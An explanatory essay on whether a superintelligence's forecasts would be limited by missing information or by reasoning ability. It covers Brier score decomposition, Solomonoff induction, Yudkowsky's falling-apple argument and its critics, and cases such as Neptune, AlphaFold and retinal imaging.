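# Is prediction limited by intelligence or by information? The debate over what a superintelligence could foresee

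## What does it mean to say that prediction is limited by information rather than intelligence?

A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster lacked a fact that would have changed the answer, or because the forecaster drew a poor conclusion from the facts available. Statisticians and researchers who study human judgement have long tried to separate these two causes of error. The distinction is now also part of the debate over superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If forecasts of elections, wars and markets fail mainly for lack of evidence, a superintelligence with the same evidence as people would predict little better than the best people do now. If they fail mainly because people reason badly about the evidence they have, it might predict far better.

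A coin toss is hard to predict because spectators lack the evidence they need. The coin obeys Newton's laws, so anyone who knew its starting position, upward force and spin precisely enough could calculate how it will land. Spectators don't know these things, so they give heads a 50% chance. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips by 48 people, of which 50.0% came up heads. A more intelligent spectator would have called heads no more accurately than a less intelligent one.

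A long chess combination is hard instead because there are too many continuations to check. The player can see every piece and knows the rules, which is all the information needed to work out whether a sacrifice wins against the best replies. Databases of perfect play cover positions with up to seven pieces, but nobody has solved the full game. Still, stronger players see more in the same position. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a system can learn a great deal through computation alone.

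Here, "signal" means the information about an outcome that a predictor's evidence contains, and "capability" means the ability to turn that evidence into an accurate forecast, including the computing this takes. A prediction is information-limited if better reasoning on the same evidence would hardly improve it, and capability-limited if better reasoning would clearly improve it. The coin toss is information-limited, and the chess combination is capability-limited. Most of what people want to foresee lies somewhere between these two, and the debate is about where it lies.

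*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats geopolitics as a field where more intelligence would help little, and predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued the opposite, that a much better reasoner could draw far more from the same evidence than people do. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, leans toward Yudkowsky's view and gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans. It also makes two points that it says neither side should contest. The best possible forecaster must be at least slightly better than anyone alive, if only because even the best human sometimes has a bad day, and no forecaster can be right about everything, because some questions depend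 on quantum events.

The remaining dispute is over the size of the headroom, the gap between the best current forecasters and the best forecast the evidence allows. Headroom can be small because humans already do a task almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because even a superintelligence could not do it well. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* calls the second case a "low ceiling", and Narayanan and Kapoor think geopolitical forecasting has one.

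Nick Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence includes the possibility that a system able to improve its own intelligence would do so faster and faster, until nobody could stop it. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replied that such a system would have to get much better at prediction, because hacking and social manipulation depend partly on predicting how networks and people will respond. He then considered how a reasoner could improve its predictions. It can compute more accurately until it reaches perfect accuracy, and faster until it reaches the limits of its hardware. It cannot reason its way to a better prior (the probabilities it starts from before seeing data), because the prior is by definition whatever it has not learned from data. It can get better data, but these come from outside, and the environment partly determines how quickly they arrive. Benthall concluded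 that self-modification alone would not produce such runaway growth in intelligence.

His list is a good one, and it emphasizes data, as the information side does. But a ceiling on accuracy is only the point where improvement must stop, and people could be well below it now. Chess has a ceiling too, which is perfect play, and programs passed the human champions by a wide margin without reaching it.

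### How forecasters keep score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Somebody who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, and somebody who is always certain and always right scores 0. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that any departure from one's best estimate, whether towards boldness or caution, makes one's expected score worse.

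A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. It is easy to be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) makes this point about always forecasting the long-run frequency, and shows that the Brier score and related scores improve when forecasts are more informative as well as when they are better calibrated.

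The debate often refers to two human benchmarks, superforecasters and prediction markets. A superforecaster is a person whom tournament organisers have selected for top accuracy. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 63 cents works as a forecast of roughly 63%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) repeats the standard reason for trusting these prices, which is that anyone who thinks a contract is mispriced can profit by taking the other side. One cannot tell from a good score alone whether the accuracy came from better thinking or from more evidence, because the superforecaster may have found a document that others missed, and the market pools what thousands of traders separately know.

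### Splitting the error in two

The algebra that separates them is short. Let p be the probability that the evidence warrants: among all the cases in which the evidence looks just like this, the share in which the event happens. Let f be the probability that the forecaster states. With probability p the event happens and she pays (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it does not and she pays f². Multiply this out and her expected cost is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Averaged over questions, with E for the average:

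expected Brier score = E[p(1 − p)] + E[(f − p)²]

The first term does not depend on the forecaster's answer. It is the information limit, or irreducible error, that remains even when someone uses the available evidence perfectly. The second term is the capability shortfall, which is zero only if the forecaster always states what the evidence warrants. If she has evidence that did not go into p, p must be recalculated for the split to hold. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves the same identity for every score under which forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

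For the coin toss, p is one half, so the first term is 0.25 and a spectator who says 50% has no shortfall. For the chess position, p is either 0 or 1, so the first term is zero and all of the error is shortfall.

In an intermediate case, forecasters predict whether bills will pass a parliament, and the only public evidence is a newspaper's count of declared votes. The count looks favourable half the time, and 70% of those bills pass. When it looks unfavourable, 30% pass. One forecaster ignores the newspaper and always says 50%. Another reads it and overreacts, saying 90% or 10%. A third reads it and says 70% or 30%. A fourth has also seen the party leaders' private count, and the two counts together justify a forecast of 90% or 10%.

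| Forecast | Evidence | Information limit | Capability shortfall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | Newspaper count | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | Newspaper count | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 70% or 30% | Newspaper count | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 10% | Both counts | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The forecaster who overreacts to the vote count in the newspaper scores no better than her colleague who always says 50%. Bröcker warned that a better-informed forecaster need not outscore a worse-informed one, because poor calibration can cancel the advantage. But her error is easier to fix than his. Bills to which she gives 90% pass 70% of the time, so an editor who has never seen the vote count could correct her forecasts by printing 70% wherever she wrote 90%, and 30% wherever she wrote 10%. No editor could do this for the colleague. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since half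 of all bills pass, but they retain no information from the count.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado formally separate these two faults, miscalibration and the loss of information between the evidence and the forecast. Replacing each stated probability with a corrected one can fix only miscalibration. In their example, a forecaster says 50% where the evidence warrants 90% or 10%, which adds 0.16 to the expected squared error even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has reached the information limit.

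The private count is worth 0.12, the difference between 0.21 and 0.09. When the newspaper's count warrants a probability of 70%, adding the private count raises it to 90% three times in four and lowers it to 10% one time in four. These must average to 70%, or 70% would not have been the right reading of the newspaper's count. The probability therefore moves by 0.2 three quarters of the time and by 0.6 one quarter of the time, and the average of the squared moves is 0.12. In general, new evidence is worth the average squared distance by which it moves a perfect reasoner's probability, so evidence that would not change her probability is worth nothing.

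The missing evidence matters three times as much as the bad reasoning in this example only because of the numbers chosen. If the newspaper's count had warranted a forecast of 95% or 5%, the man who always says 50% would still score 0.25, but about 0.20 of that would come from his bad reasoning.

### The same split in bits

Information theory expresses the idea without relying on squared errors. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome Y, measured in bits, before anyone looks at the evidence X. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left after using the evidence perfectly. The difference between the two is the mutual information I(X;Y), the amount of uncertainty that the evidence can remove.

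For the bills, H(Y) is one bit. The newspaper's count leaves 0.88 bits, so it contains only 0.12 bits about the outcome. Both counts together leave 0.47 bits. The matching score is the logarithmic one, which penalizes a forecaster by −log₂ of the probability she gave to what happened. Her expected penalty is H(Y|X) plus a term for her departure from the warranted probability. Under this score the overreacting forecaster averages 1.10 bits, worse than the 1.00 of her colleague who never reads the newspaper, because outcomes she had nearly ruled out keep happening, each with a penalty of 3.3 bits. The scoring rule thus affects the size of a capability shortfall but not whether there is one.

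Under a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation performed on X can raise its mutual information with Y. Rearranging, summarising or studying the newspaper cannot turn its 0.12 bits into 0.13. This is the purest form of the information side's argument, and the mathematics is beyond dispute. Applying it to the world raises three difficulties.

### Available to whom?

Irreducible error is always relative to some body of evidence, and "the available evidence" can mean at least three things: the evidence the forecaster already has, the evidence the forecaster could obtain with effort, or every relevant fact in the physical world, recorded or not. For an election, these might be the published polls, the further polls and leaked memos that a determined inquirer could get, and the present state of every voter's brain.

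The information limit for a coin toss depends on what the forecaster knows. For a spectator who has not looked at the coin before the toss, the limit is a Brier score of 0.25. Seeing which side starts face up lowers it by only about 0.00006, since Bartoš and colleagues found in 350,757 flips that coins land on the side they started from 50.8% of the time. Knowing who is tossing can help more. One participant's coins landed on their starting side in 60% of 2,800 flips, and if that is her real rate, the limit for her tosses is 0.24. Full knowledge of the starting conditions would lower the limit much further. According to the Mathematical Association of America (2009), Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery built a machine that could make a coin come up heads every time, because tosses with the same force have the same result. The machine removes the uncertainty by setting the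 starting conditions itself, rather than by predicting an ordinary toss.

Writers on both sides shift between these meanings. Narayanan and Kapoor define irreducible error as unavoidable error "due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", which makes it a property of elections and wars themselves. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado treat it as relative to what the forecaster observes. They then divide the error that remains after perfect use of the evidence into a part that knowing the unobserved facts would remove and a part that would remain even if the forecaster knew the full state of the world. Evidence that forecasters have reached the limit set by what they observe therefore does not show that they have reached the limit set by the phenomenon. For example, showing that the best forecasters use the published polls perfectly does not establish a limit for a system that commissions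 its own polls.

Voters' brain states may contain the answer to how an election will turn out, but nobody has a record of them. Reasoning well about the polls does not supply that missing information. Capability advocates may make the opposite mistake by inferring that an intelligent enough system would have the answer because the world contains it.

### Information that is present but out of reach

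The second difficulty is that the theorem assumes a reasoner with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. By the standard definition, these contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. But an intelligence officer who intercepts them without the key can get almost no information from them.

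Xu and colleagues address this by measuring information relative to a particular reasoner. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the reasoner can use. The reasoner's remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y|X), is the lowest average logarithmic penalty that any method in V achieves when predicting Y from X, and the usable information is the amount by which access to X lowers that penalty. If V contains every possible method, these quantities become Shannon's entropy and mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the evidence can create usable information. Decryption does this, as does a neural network that turns a photograph's pixels into features from which a simple rule can name the object. The data processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information, and Xu and colleagues consider this the right result.

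In this framework, a more capable system has a larger V, and enlarging V can never increase the remaining uncertainty. The two sides disagree about how far H_V(Y|X) would fall for elections or markets if V grew from the methods of the best human team to those of a superintelligence, and how soon it would level off at H(Y|X).

Sometimes greater intelligence would hardly reduce the forecasting error, even when that error is far above the information limit. A cryptographic random-number generator uses a fixed rule to stretch a short secret seed into a long stream of bits. As Finzi and colleagues explain, the output of a good generator looks random to any observer who lacks the seed and has limited computing time (technically, time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the seed). Cryptographers conjecture, but have not proved, that such generators exist, and banks and governments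 rely on them. Suppose someone has watched a long stretch of output and must predict the next bit. The evidence determines the answer, so the information limit is zero and the whole Brier score of 0.25 from a 50% forecast counts as capability shortfall, as in chess. Yet a 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and there is no known shortcut for finding the right one, so a superintelligence would presumably still forecast 50%. Anyone with a copy of the 32-byte seed could predict every later bit on an old laptop.

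Measuring a shortfall against perfect reasoning can greatly overstate what any real system would gain from being more intelligent. The relevant benchmark is the best reasoning that a system we could build would be capable of. In chess, that turned out to be far better than human play, but in cryptography it falls far short of perfect reasoning.

Even when a forecaster can extract the information in the evidence, doing so may not be worth the effort. Computational mechanics, a branch of the study of complex systems, offers a way to measure this. It groups the possible states of the evidence so that any two states that warrant the same forecast fall into the same group. To make the best possible forecast from the evidence, one needs to know only which group it belongs to. The entropy of the groups, C, is called the forecasting complexity, and it is the number of bits about the evidence that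 the forecaster has to get right. Dividing I(X;Y) by C gives the share of those bits that reduces uncertainty about the outcome, which is never more than 1.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, counts the heads, and then tosses a second coin weighted so that its chance of heads equals that proportion. Predicting the second coin as well as possible requires the exact count, which takes about 4.4 bits to specify. But knowing the count provides only about 0.007 bits of information about the second toss, because the count is nearly always close to 50 and the second coin is therefore nearly fair. Someone who knows the count gets an average Brier score of 0.2475, where lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If long-range political forecasting is like this, then expertise can be real and hard to acquire while adding very little accuracy, and more intelligence would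 add little too. Nobody knows whether it is, because nobody has measured how much information the best political forecasts require or how much that information would improve them.

The ratio also doesn't capture every kind of difficulty. For the next bit of the random-number generator, C and the mutual information are both one bit, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. Forecasting complexity measures how much the forecaster has to know in the end and leaves out the work needed to figure it out.

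### Which limit binds

The third difficulty is the word "limited" itself. Calling a limit the binding one means that relaxing it would bring the next improvement in forecasts. This is easily confused with the claim that the limit causes most of the error, but one claim can be true without the other.

Missing evidence accounts for 0.21 of the 0.25 error of the man who always says 50%, and ignoring the newspaper accounts for only 0.04. Yet giving him the private count would not change his score, because he would ignore that too. He has to learn to read first, which would lower his error by 0.04, and the private count could then lower it by another 0.12. He is therefore limited by capability now and will be limited by information once he can read, even though most of his error was due to missing information from the start.

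His overreacting colleague is in a different situation. Better reasoning about the newspaper would improve her score by 0.04. If she instead saw both counts but kept her bad habit, saying 99% or 1% where 90% or 10% is right, her score would improve from 0.25 to about 0.10. Since either change would help, both her reasoning and her information limit her predictions. Whether she should take a statistics course or cultivate a source among the party leaders depends on how much time and money each would take. Both limits also apply to a more capable AI system. It may predict only slightly better than people from evidence they share, but much better from evidence that only it can interpret, because reasoning ability also determines how much a new piece of evidence improves a prediction.

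This is hard to settle for real forecasts because nobody observes p. A tournament produces forecasts and outcomes, and a Brier score of 0.21 could come from flawless reasoning about ambiguous evidence or mediocre reasoning about clear evidence. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado can estimate the separate terms only with a stand-in for p, either the known truth in a simulation or a powerful reference model. For a single election or war, people can also disagree about which past cases count as having the same evidence.

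Comparing forecasters partly solves this problem. If they all had the same evidence and one beat the rest over enough questions, the rest had a capability shortfall at least as large as the gap in performance. A tie among the best forecasters is less conclusive, because they may all have reached the limit of the evidence or may all be missing the same thing.

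## How much more could a better reasoner extract from the same evidence?

Yudkowsky thinks that even the best human scientists miss most of what their evidence contains. He argued this in two pieces he published a day apart in 2008, the essay "Einstein's Speed" and the short story "That Alien Message".

The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people of Einstein's ability are common. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second, and astronomers read each change as a bit. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half. Scientists notice that the bits nearly repeat every 32 places and every 16,384, and they arrange them into a grid. Two theories survive years of scrutiny. In one, the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and in the other it encodes a cellular automaton (a board of cells that change by a fixed rule).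 Ten years later a second grid arrives, which fits small motions of the five-dimensional objects. By the time the fifth grid arrives, the scientists largely know what it will show. The story ends by revealing that humanity stands for the AI and the senders for its slow makers, for whom those decades of human thought pass in moments.

Without the story, the argument runs roughly like this:

- Premise 1: The laws of physics are short. Bernhard Riemann even worked out the geometry of curved space before Einstein had a use for it.
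- Premise 2: Finite data limit what anyone can deduce, but the limit is generous. One bit can be expected to remove up to half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses.
- Premise 3: Human science, including Einstein's, stays far below that limit.
- Premise 4: A superintelligence would come much closer to it.
- Conclusion: A superintelligence could learn from a handful of observations what took humans centuries.

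Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam. He wrote that by the third frame it would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as curved space and time, "under direct consideration", though perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. He added that it might guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

It follows from the second premise that thirty bits can, at best, single out one hypothesis from a billion. A weaker reasoner who rules out only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each bit needs 72. Intelligence can therefore substitute for data, and here it reduces the amount needed by a factor of 2.4. But if two theories predict exactly the same bits, neither reasoner can tell them apart, however many bits they get. Something like this happens in the story. Brilliant people study the first grid for years without ruling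 out either theory, and then 128 bits of the second grid are enough to discredit the cellular automata.

The story is also fiction, and Yudkowsky could give his scientists a message that had a solution. His real evidence is Einstein.

### How little data did Einstein need?

Einstein had the same published physics as his colleagues. He began from the principle that somebody in a closed room should not be able to tell how fast the room is moving. To reconcile this with Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which contain a fixed speed of light, he had to revise the ordinary notions of space and time, and the result was special relativity. He then tried to extend the idea to acceleration. Physicists already knew that the mass that resists a push always equals the mass on which gravity pulls. If gravity is a kind of inertia, that explains why the two are equal, and a planet follows the straightest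 available path through curved spacetime. Einstein looked for the simplest equations that fit this description, and from them he obtained the correct orbit of Mercury, which turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls this a "postdiction", since astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades.

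In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein was still learning from data. Einstein used the known laws to infer what kind of law nature tends to have, which narrowed the search for the next one. Yudkowsky also imagines an Earth where physicists patched Newton's theory with one correction for Mercury, another for clocks in aeroplanes and so on, and only much later merged the patches into general relativity. These physicists would insist that not even a superintelligence could have found general relativity from Mercury's orbit alone, mistaking a limit of their own reasoning for a lack of information.

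Einstein's path to general relativity was less direct than the essay suggests. One reader commented that from 1913 to 1915 he dropped the requirement that his equations hold in every coordinate system. He returned to it partly because the substitute theory gave a figure for Mercury's orbit that was too small by a factor of two. A reply in the thread said "Correction accepted." Another reader added that Einstein at first miscalculated how much the Sun bends starlight, and that astronomers, by luck, did not measure it until he had corrected the mistake.

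Einstein's case shows that one person can get far more out of shared evidence than everyone else. But he had two centuries of physics to draw on, and he needed a measurement to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky himself grants that people remember those who guessed right first, and that armchair reasoning has often failed.

### What three frames leave open

A system watching a webcam would not have Maxwell's equations, a table of planetary orbits or observations of Mercury. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the falling-apple claim in detail and took it to mean that three frames of the apple would make Newtonian gravity a leading hypothesis, and that one frame each of an apple and some grass would give general relativity a decent probability. Yudkowsky could also be read as claiming only that the system would think of the equations. That would not mean it had deduced them,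 since, as titotal remarks, a monkey at a typewriter could also produce them.

The physicist concedes that if the apple has turned slightly between two frames, a clever system could infer a solid object in three-dimensional space, because points near the apple's middle will have shifted more than points near its edge. Three frames give two displacements, and the difference between them gives one estimate of the acceleration. Checking that the acceleration is constant takes at least a fourth frame. After that, each new frame quickly becomes less informative, and by frame 21 the system can predict nearly everything in the next one.

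It can't work out why the apple accelerates. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The ground might exert the same constant pull on everything, or the apple might have some unseen property like electric charge. Perhaps objects just speed up unless something stops them. These theories fit the frames as well as Newton's law, under which all masses attract each other with a force that falls with the square of the distance. Newton's law initially seems less plausible, because it requires an invisible body below the picture about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple.

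A longer video would not help much either. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them roughly a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds (the figure in titotal's post is ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the mass). A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. The Earth's gravity weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million over a metre of height, far too little for a webcam to register, so the system could not tell an inverse-square law from a constant force. The difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the apple is smaller still. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two bodies in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

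The post opens with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence would get from these to general relativity. This is a trick, because both pictures were computer graphics made with software that used neither Newton's law of gravitation nor Einstein's. A human viewer thinks of gravity at once because she knows that there is a planet under the apple and that photographs usually show real things. She learned this from other evidence, and her "deduction" of gravity from the pictures relies mostly on that prior knowledge.

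Yudkowsky's side can fairly reply that Newton's theory is not obviously simpler than Einstein's. Einstein's equations are compact when written in terms of curved geometry, and they may be the more natural choice for anyone who already accepts special relativity. So general relativity could well be on the superintelligence's list. But a list long enough to include it after three frames would also include countless other theories that fit equally well. This hardly matters for the apple's next position, since nearly all of them give the same prediction for frame four. They would give different predictions for Mercury or for a clock in a satellite, though, and the superintelligence would not know which to believe.

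### The ideal reasoner behind the claim

Yudkowsky's standard for what data contain is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method starts with every program a general-purpose computer could run. It turns the preference for simple explanations into an exact rule by giving a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far and forecasts the next bit from a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

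Suppose the data come from some process μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Let M be the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to the next bit being 1, and μ the probability that the true process gives it. The theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states it, is

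expected sum of (M − μ)² over all forecasts ≤ K × ln 2 / 2

Each term of the sum is the capability shortfall (f − p)² from the split of the Brier score. The theorem therefore caps the total shortfall, even over infinitely many forecasts. The cap does not include any irreducible error, which would remain even if the forecasts came from μ itself.

As *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, the proof relies on the fact that M is a weighted average that includes the true process with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. M therefore never gives a sequence less than 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. This means that M's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the true process by at most K bits, however long the sequence is. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a bound on squared error of ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35, per bit.

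For a sequence with no randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a corresponding limit on the number of wrong predictions, about 1.4 for each bit of the program.

This makes the falling-apple claim look more plausible. If the relevant program took one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the expected total shortfall would be at most about 2,770. Three 640-by-480-pixel webcam images hold about 22 million bits, so the expected shortfall would average at most about 0.0001 per bit.

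But a program that reproduces the pixels needs more than the laws of physics. It also has to specify where the camera is, what an apple looks like and how the light falls. Marcus Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) makes the general point that a theory of the whole universe predicts nothing for a particular observer until someone adds the observer's location, which lengthens the code. After three frames, the shortest adequate program probably draws a reddish blob with a constant downward acceleration. Solomonoff's method would correctly give that program more weight, because the theorem is about forecasting pixels and does not require finding the law behind them.

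No machine can carry out Solomonoff's method, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce the required output. Solomonoff later showed that any substitute that meets the bound for every computable process must also be uncomputable. A cryptographic random-number generator shows how much this matters. If its code takes 2,000 bits and its seed another 256, the method's total shortfall stays below 800, which is what a forecaster loses by answering 50% about 3,100 times. From then on, the method would predict the output almost perfectly, while a real machine would presumably stay at 50% because it lacks usable information.

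K may also be very large. If the shortest program for world politics took a billion bits, the cap would be about 350 million points. A forecaster who answers 10,000 questions cannot lose more than 10,000 points however bad her forecasts are, so the cap would rule nothing out. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter likewise expect fast convergence in practice only if the sequence is not too complex.

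The guarantee is weaker when a predictable pattern is buried in unpredictable data, which is perhaps the most realistic case. For example, if each bit in a random string appears twice in a row, every second bit is predictable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove that for some patterns the errors on the predictable bits add up without limit, even though they shrink towards zero. The sum of the squared errors is bounded, but their bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, whereas Solomonoff's grows only in proportion to K. They obtain a better bound for some simpler kinds of pattern.

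Premise 2 therefore survives, but how close a physical machine could come to the limit is an empirical question.

### AI systems and the laws of physics

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tried a version of the experiment with planets instead of apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict orbits. It predicted orbits outside its training data almost perfectly, but when they adapted it to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a "nonsensical law of gravitation". According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and the reason remained unclear. A more capable system might do better, but this network did not need Newton's law to predict orbits well.

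AI systems do much better when a problem contains everything needed for its solution. The Russian technology site iXBT reports, in *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. Each would take a world-class expert most of a day, and the model's average cost per problem was less than $3. In several cases the physicists marked its answer wrong and then found the error in their own solution. The problems required known methods rather than new discoveries. The one problem that Astra and every other model failed asked for the differential equation behind a given curve, and it was ambiguous in the same way as the falling-apple example.

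Quantum gravity is a large-scale example. Physicists already have elaborate candidate theories but, as Science 2.0 argues, lack the experiment they need to choose between them. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran added another, which he had worked on extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that his theory reproduces the known formula for the entropy of a black hole and yields Einstein's equations at low energies. Colleagues' reactions were mixed. Even if the calculations are correct, they give physicists little reason to choose this theory over the others, because any serious rival would have to reproduce the same results.

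A more direct test of the Einstein argument would be to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that asking a current model to ignore later knowledge does not work reliably. Talkie, one of the largest models trained only on old texts, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. It is small by current standards, so its failure to make a discovery would prove little. It also cannot be tested on relativity, which was published before 1930.

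### Evidence that held more than experts had seen

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path by about two arcminutes, a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. Astronomers all over Europe had the observations. Working independently, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams assumed that Newton's law was correct and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched the region Le Verrier had identified and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. Galileo had recorded the planet in 1612 and Lalande in 1795, but both mistook it for a star.

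Le Verrier got Neptune's direction right, but he put the planet a fifth too far from the Sun and made it about twice as massive as it is. In 1859 he applied the same method to Mercury, whose unexplained motion he put at 38 arcseconds per century, and inferred that there was unseen matter close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet there, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. Le Verrier had good data both times, but Newton's law was not accurate enough to account for Mercury's motion.

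Protein structure is the strongest modern case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Christian Anfinsen's experiments around 1960 indicated that the sequence of the chain largely determines the shape, so biologists knew that the sequence held the information they needed. But for half a century they could seldom predict the shape from it, and they worked out shapes one at a time in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 of these known structures and compared each new sequence with those of related proteins. When two positions touch in the folded chain, a mutation at one often accompanies a mutation at the other, and the network could use these paired mutations as clues to the shape. In a blind test in 2020, its median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for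 the next best method.

AlphaFold is limited by both information and intelligence. John Jumper and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2021 that its accuracy falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to work from. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested its successor, AlphaFold 3, which also predicts where small molecules attach to proteins. When they replaced the amino acids that hold a molecule in place, AlphaFold 3 still put the molecule in its old position. Like the network that predicted orbits, it seems to have learned the typical cases better than the physics.

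With proteins, people knew what they were looking for, but ophthalmologists did not know that a photograph of the retina reveals a patient's sex. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in 2018 that their network could tell a man's retina from a woman's 97% of the time when shown one of each. Judy Gichoya and colleagues found in 2022 that networks could infer patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, where the corresponding figure was 91% to 99%. Radiologists could not do this, and nobody could say which features the networks used. This may be the most telling case in the debate over how much more a better reasoner could extract, because it shows that experts can be wrong when they agree that some evidence contains no signal.

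However, some of the signal may come from the hospital rather than the patient. William Lotter showed in 2024 that the way technicians take and process X-rays accounts for part of the networks' success at identifying patients' race. In the same year, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks scored 73% for beer and 63% for beans, where guessing gives 50%. Since knees presumably don't show whether someone avoids these foods, the networks probably picked up differences between clinics, machines and groups of patients. Forecasts based on such a correlation would become unreliable once a clinic bought a new scanner.

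Computers have improved more steadily at working out where photographs were taken. In 2016 Google's PlaNet had a median error of about 1,100 kilometres in a guessing game, compared with 2,300 for well-travelled humans. By 2023 a Stanford system called PIGEON placed 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the right location and had beaten one of the best-known professional players. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander gave OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, a picture of bare rocks in Nepal, and it named the right area near Mount Everest. More recently, IO+ described how the historian Mark Humphries used GPT-6.2 Astra to identify the likely author of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808, which shows a common travel route from Montreal to Fort William. The model named a French aristocrat and found a reference to his travel journal, and Humphries confirmed the match from the handwriting and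 the descriptions. This is a single success, and no one has measured how often such a model names the wrong person when given a sketchbook like this.

### Do world events have regularities of this kind?

In all of these successes, the underlying rules stayed fixed. Gravity acted on Uranus in 1846 as it had in 1781, and proteins do not fold differently because biologists study them. The reasoner also had either a known law or many examples with known answers. Le Verrier went wrong where the law he used was no longer accurate enough, and AlphaFold gets worse when there are few related sequences.

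Wars and elections provide far fewer examples to learn from. Americans have held 60 presidential elections. The Correlates of War project, a standard dataset on armed conflict, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. A network trained on only 95 labelled retinas would have learned very little about them. Parties, weapons and voters have also changed since 1816, while retinas have not, and politicians change their plans when they read a forecast.

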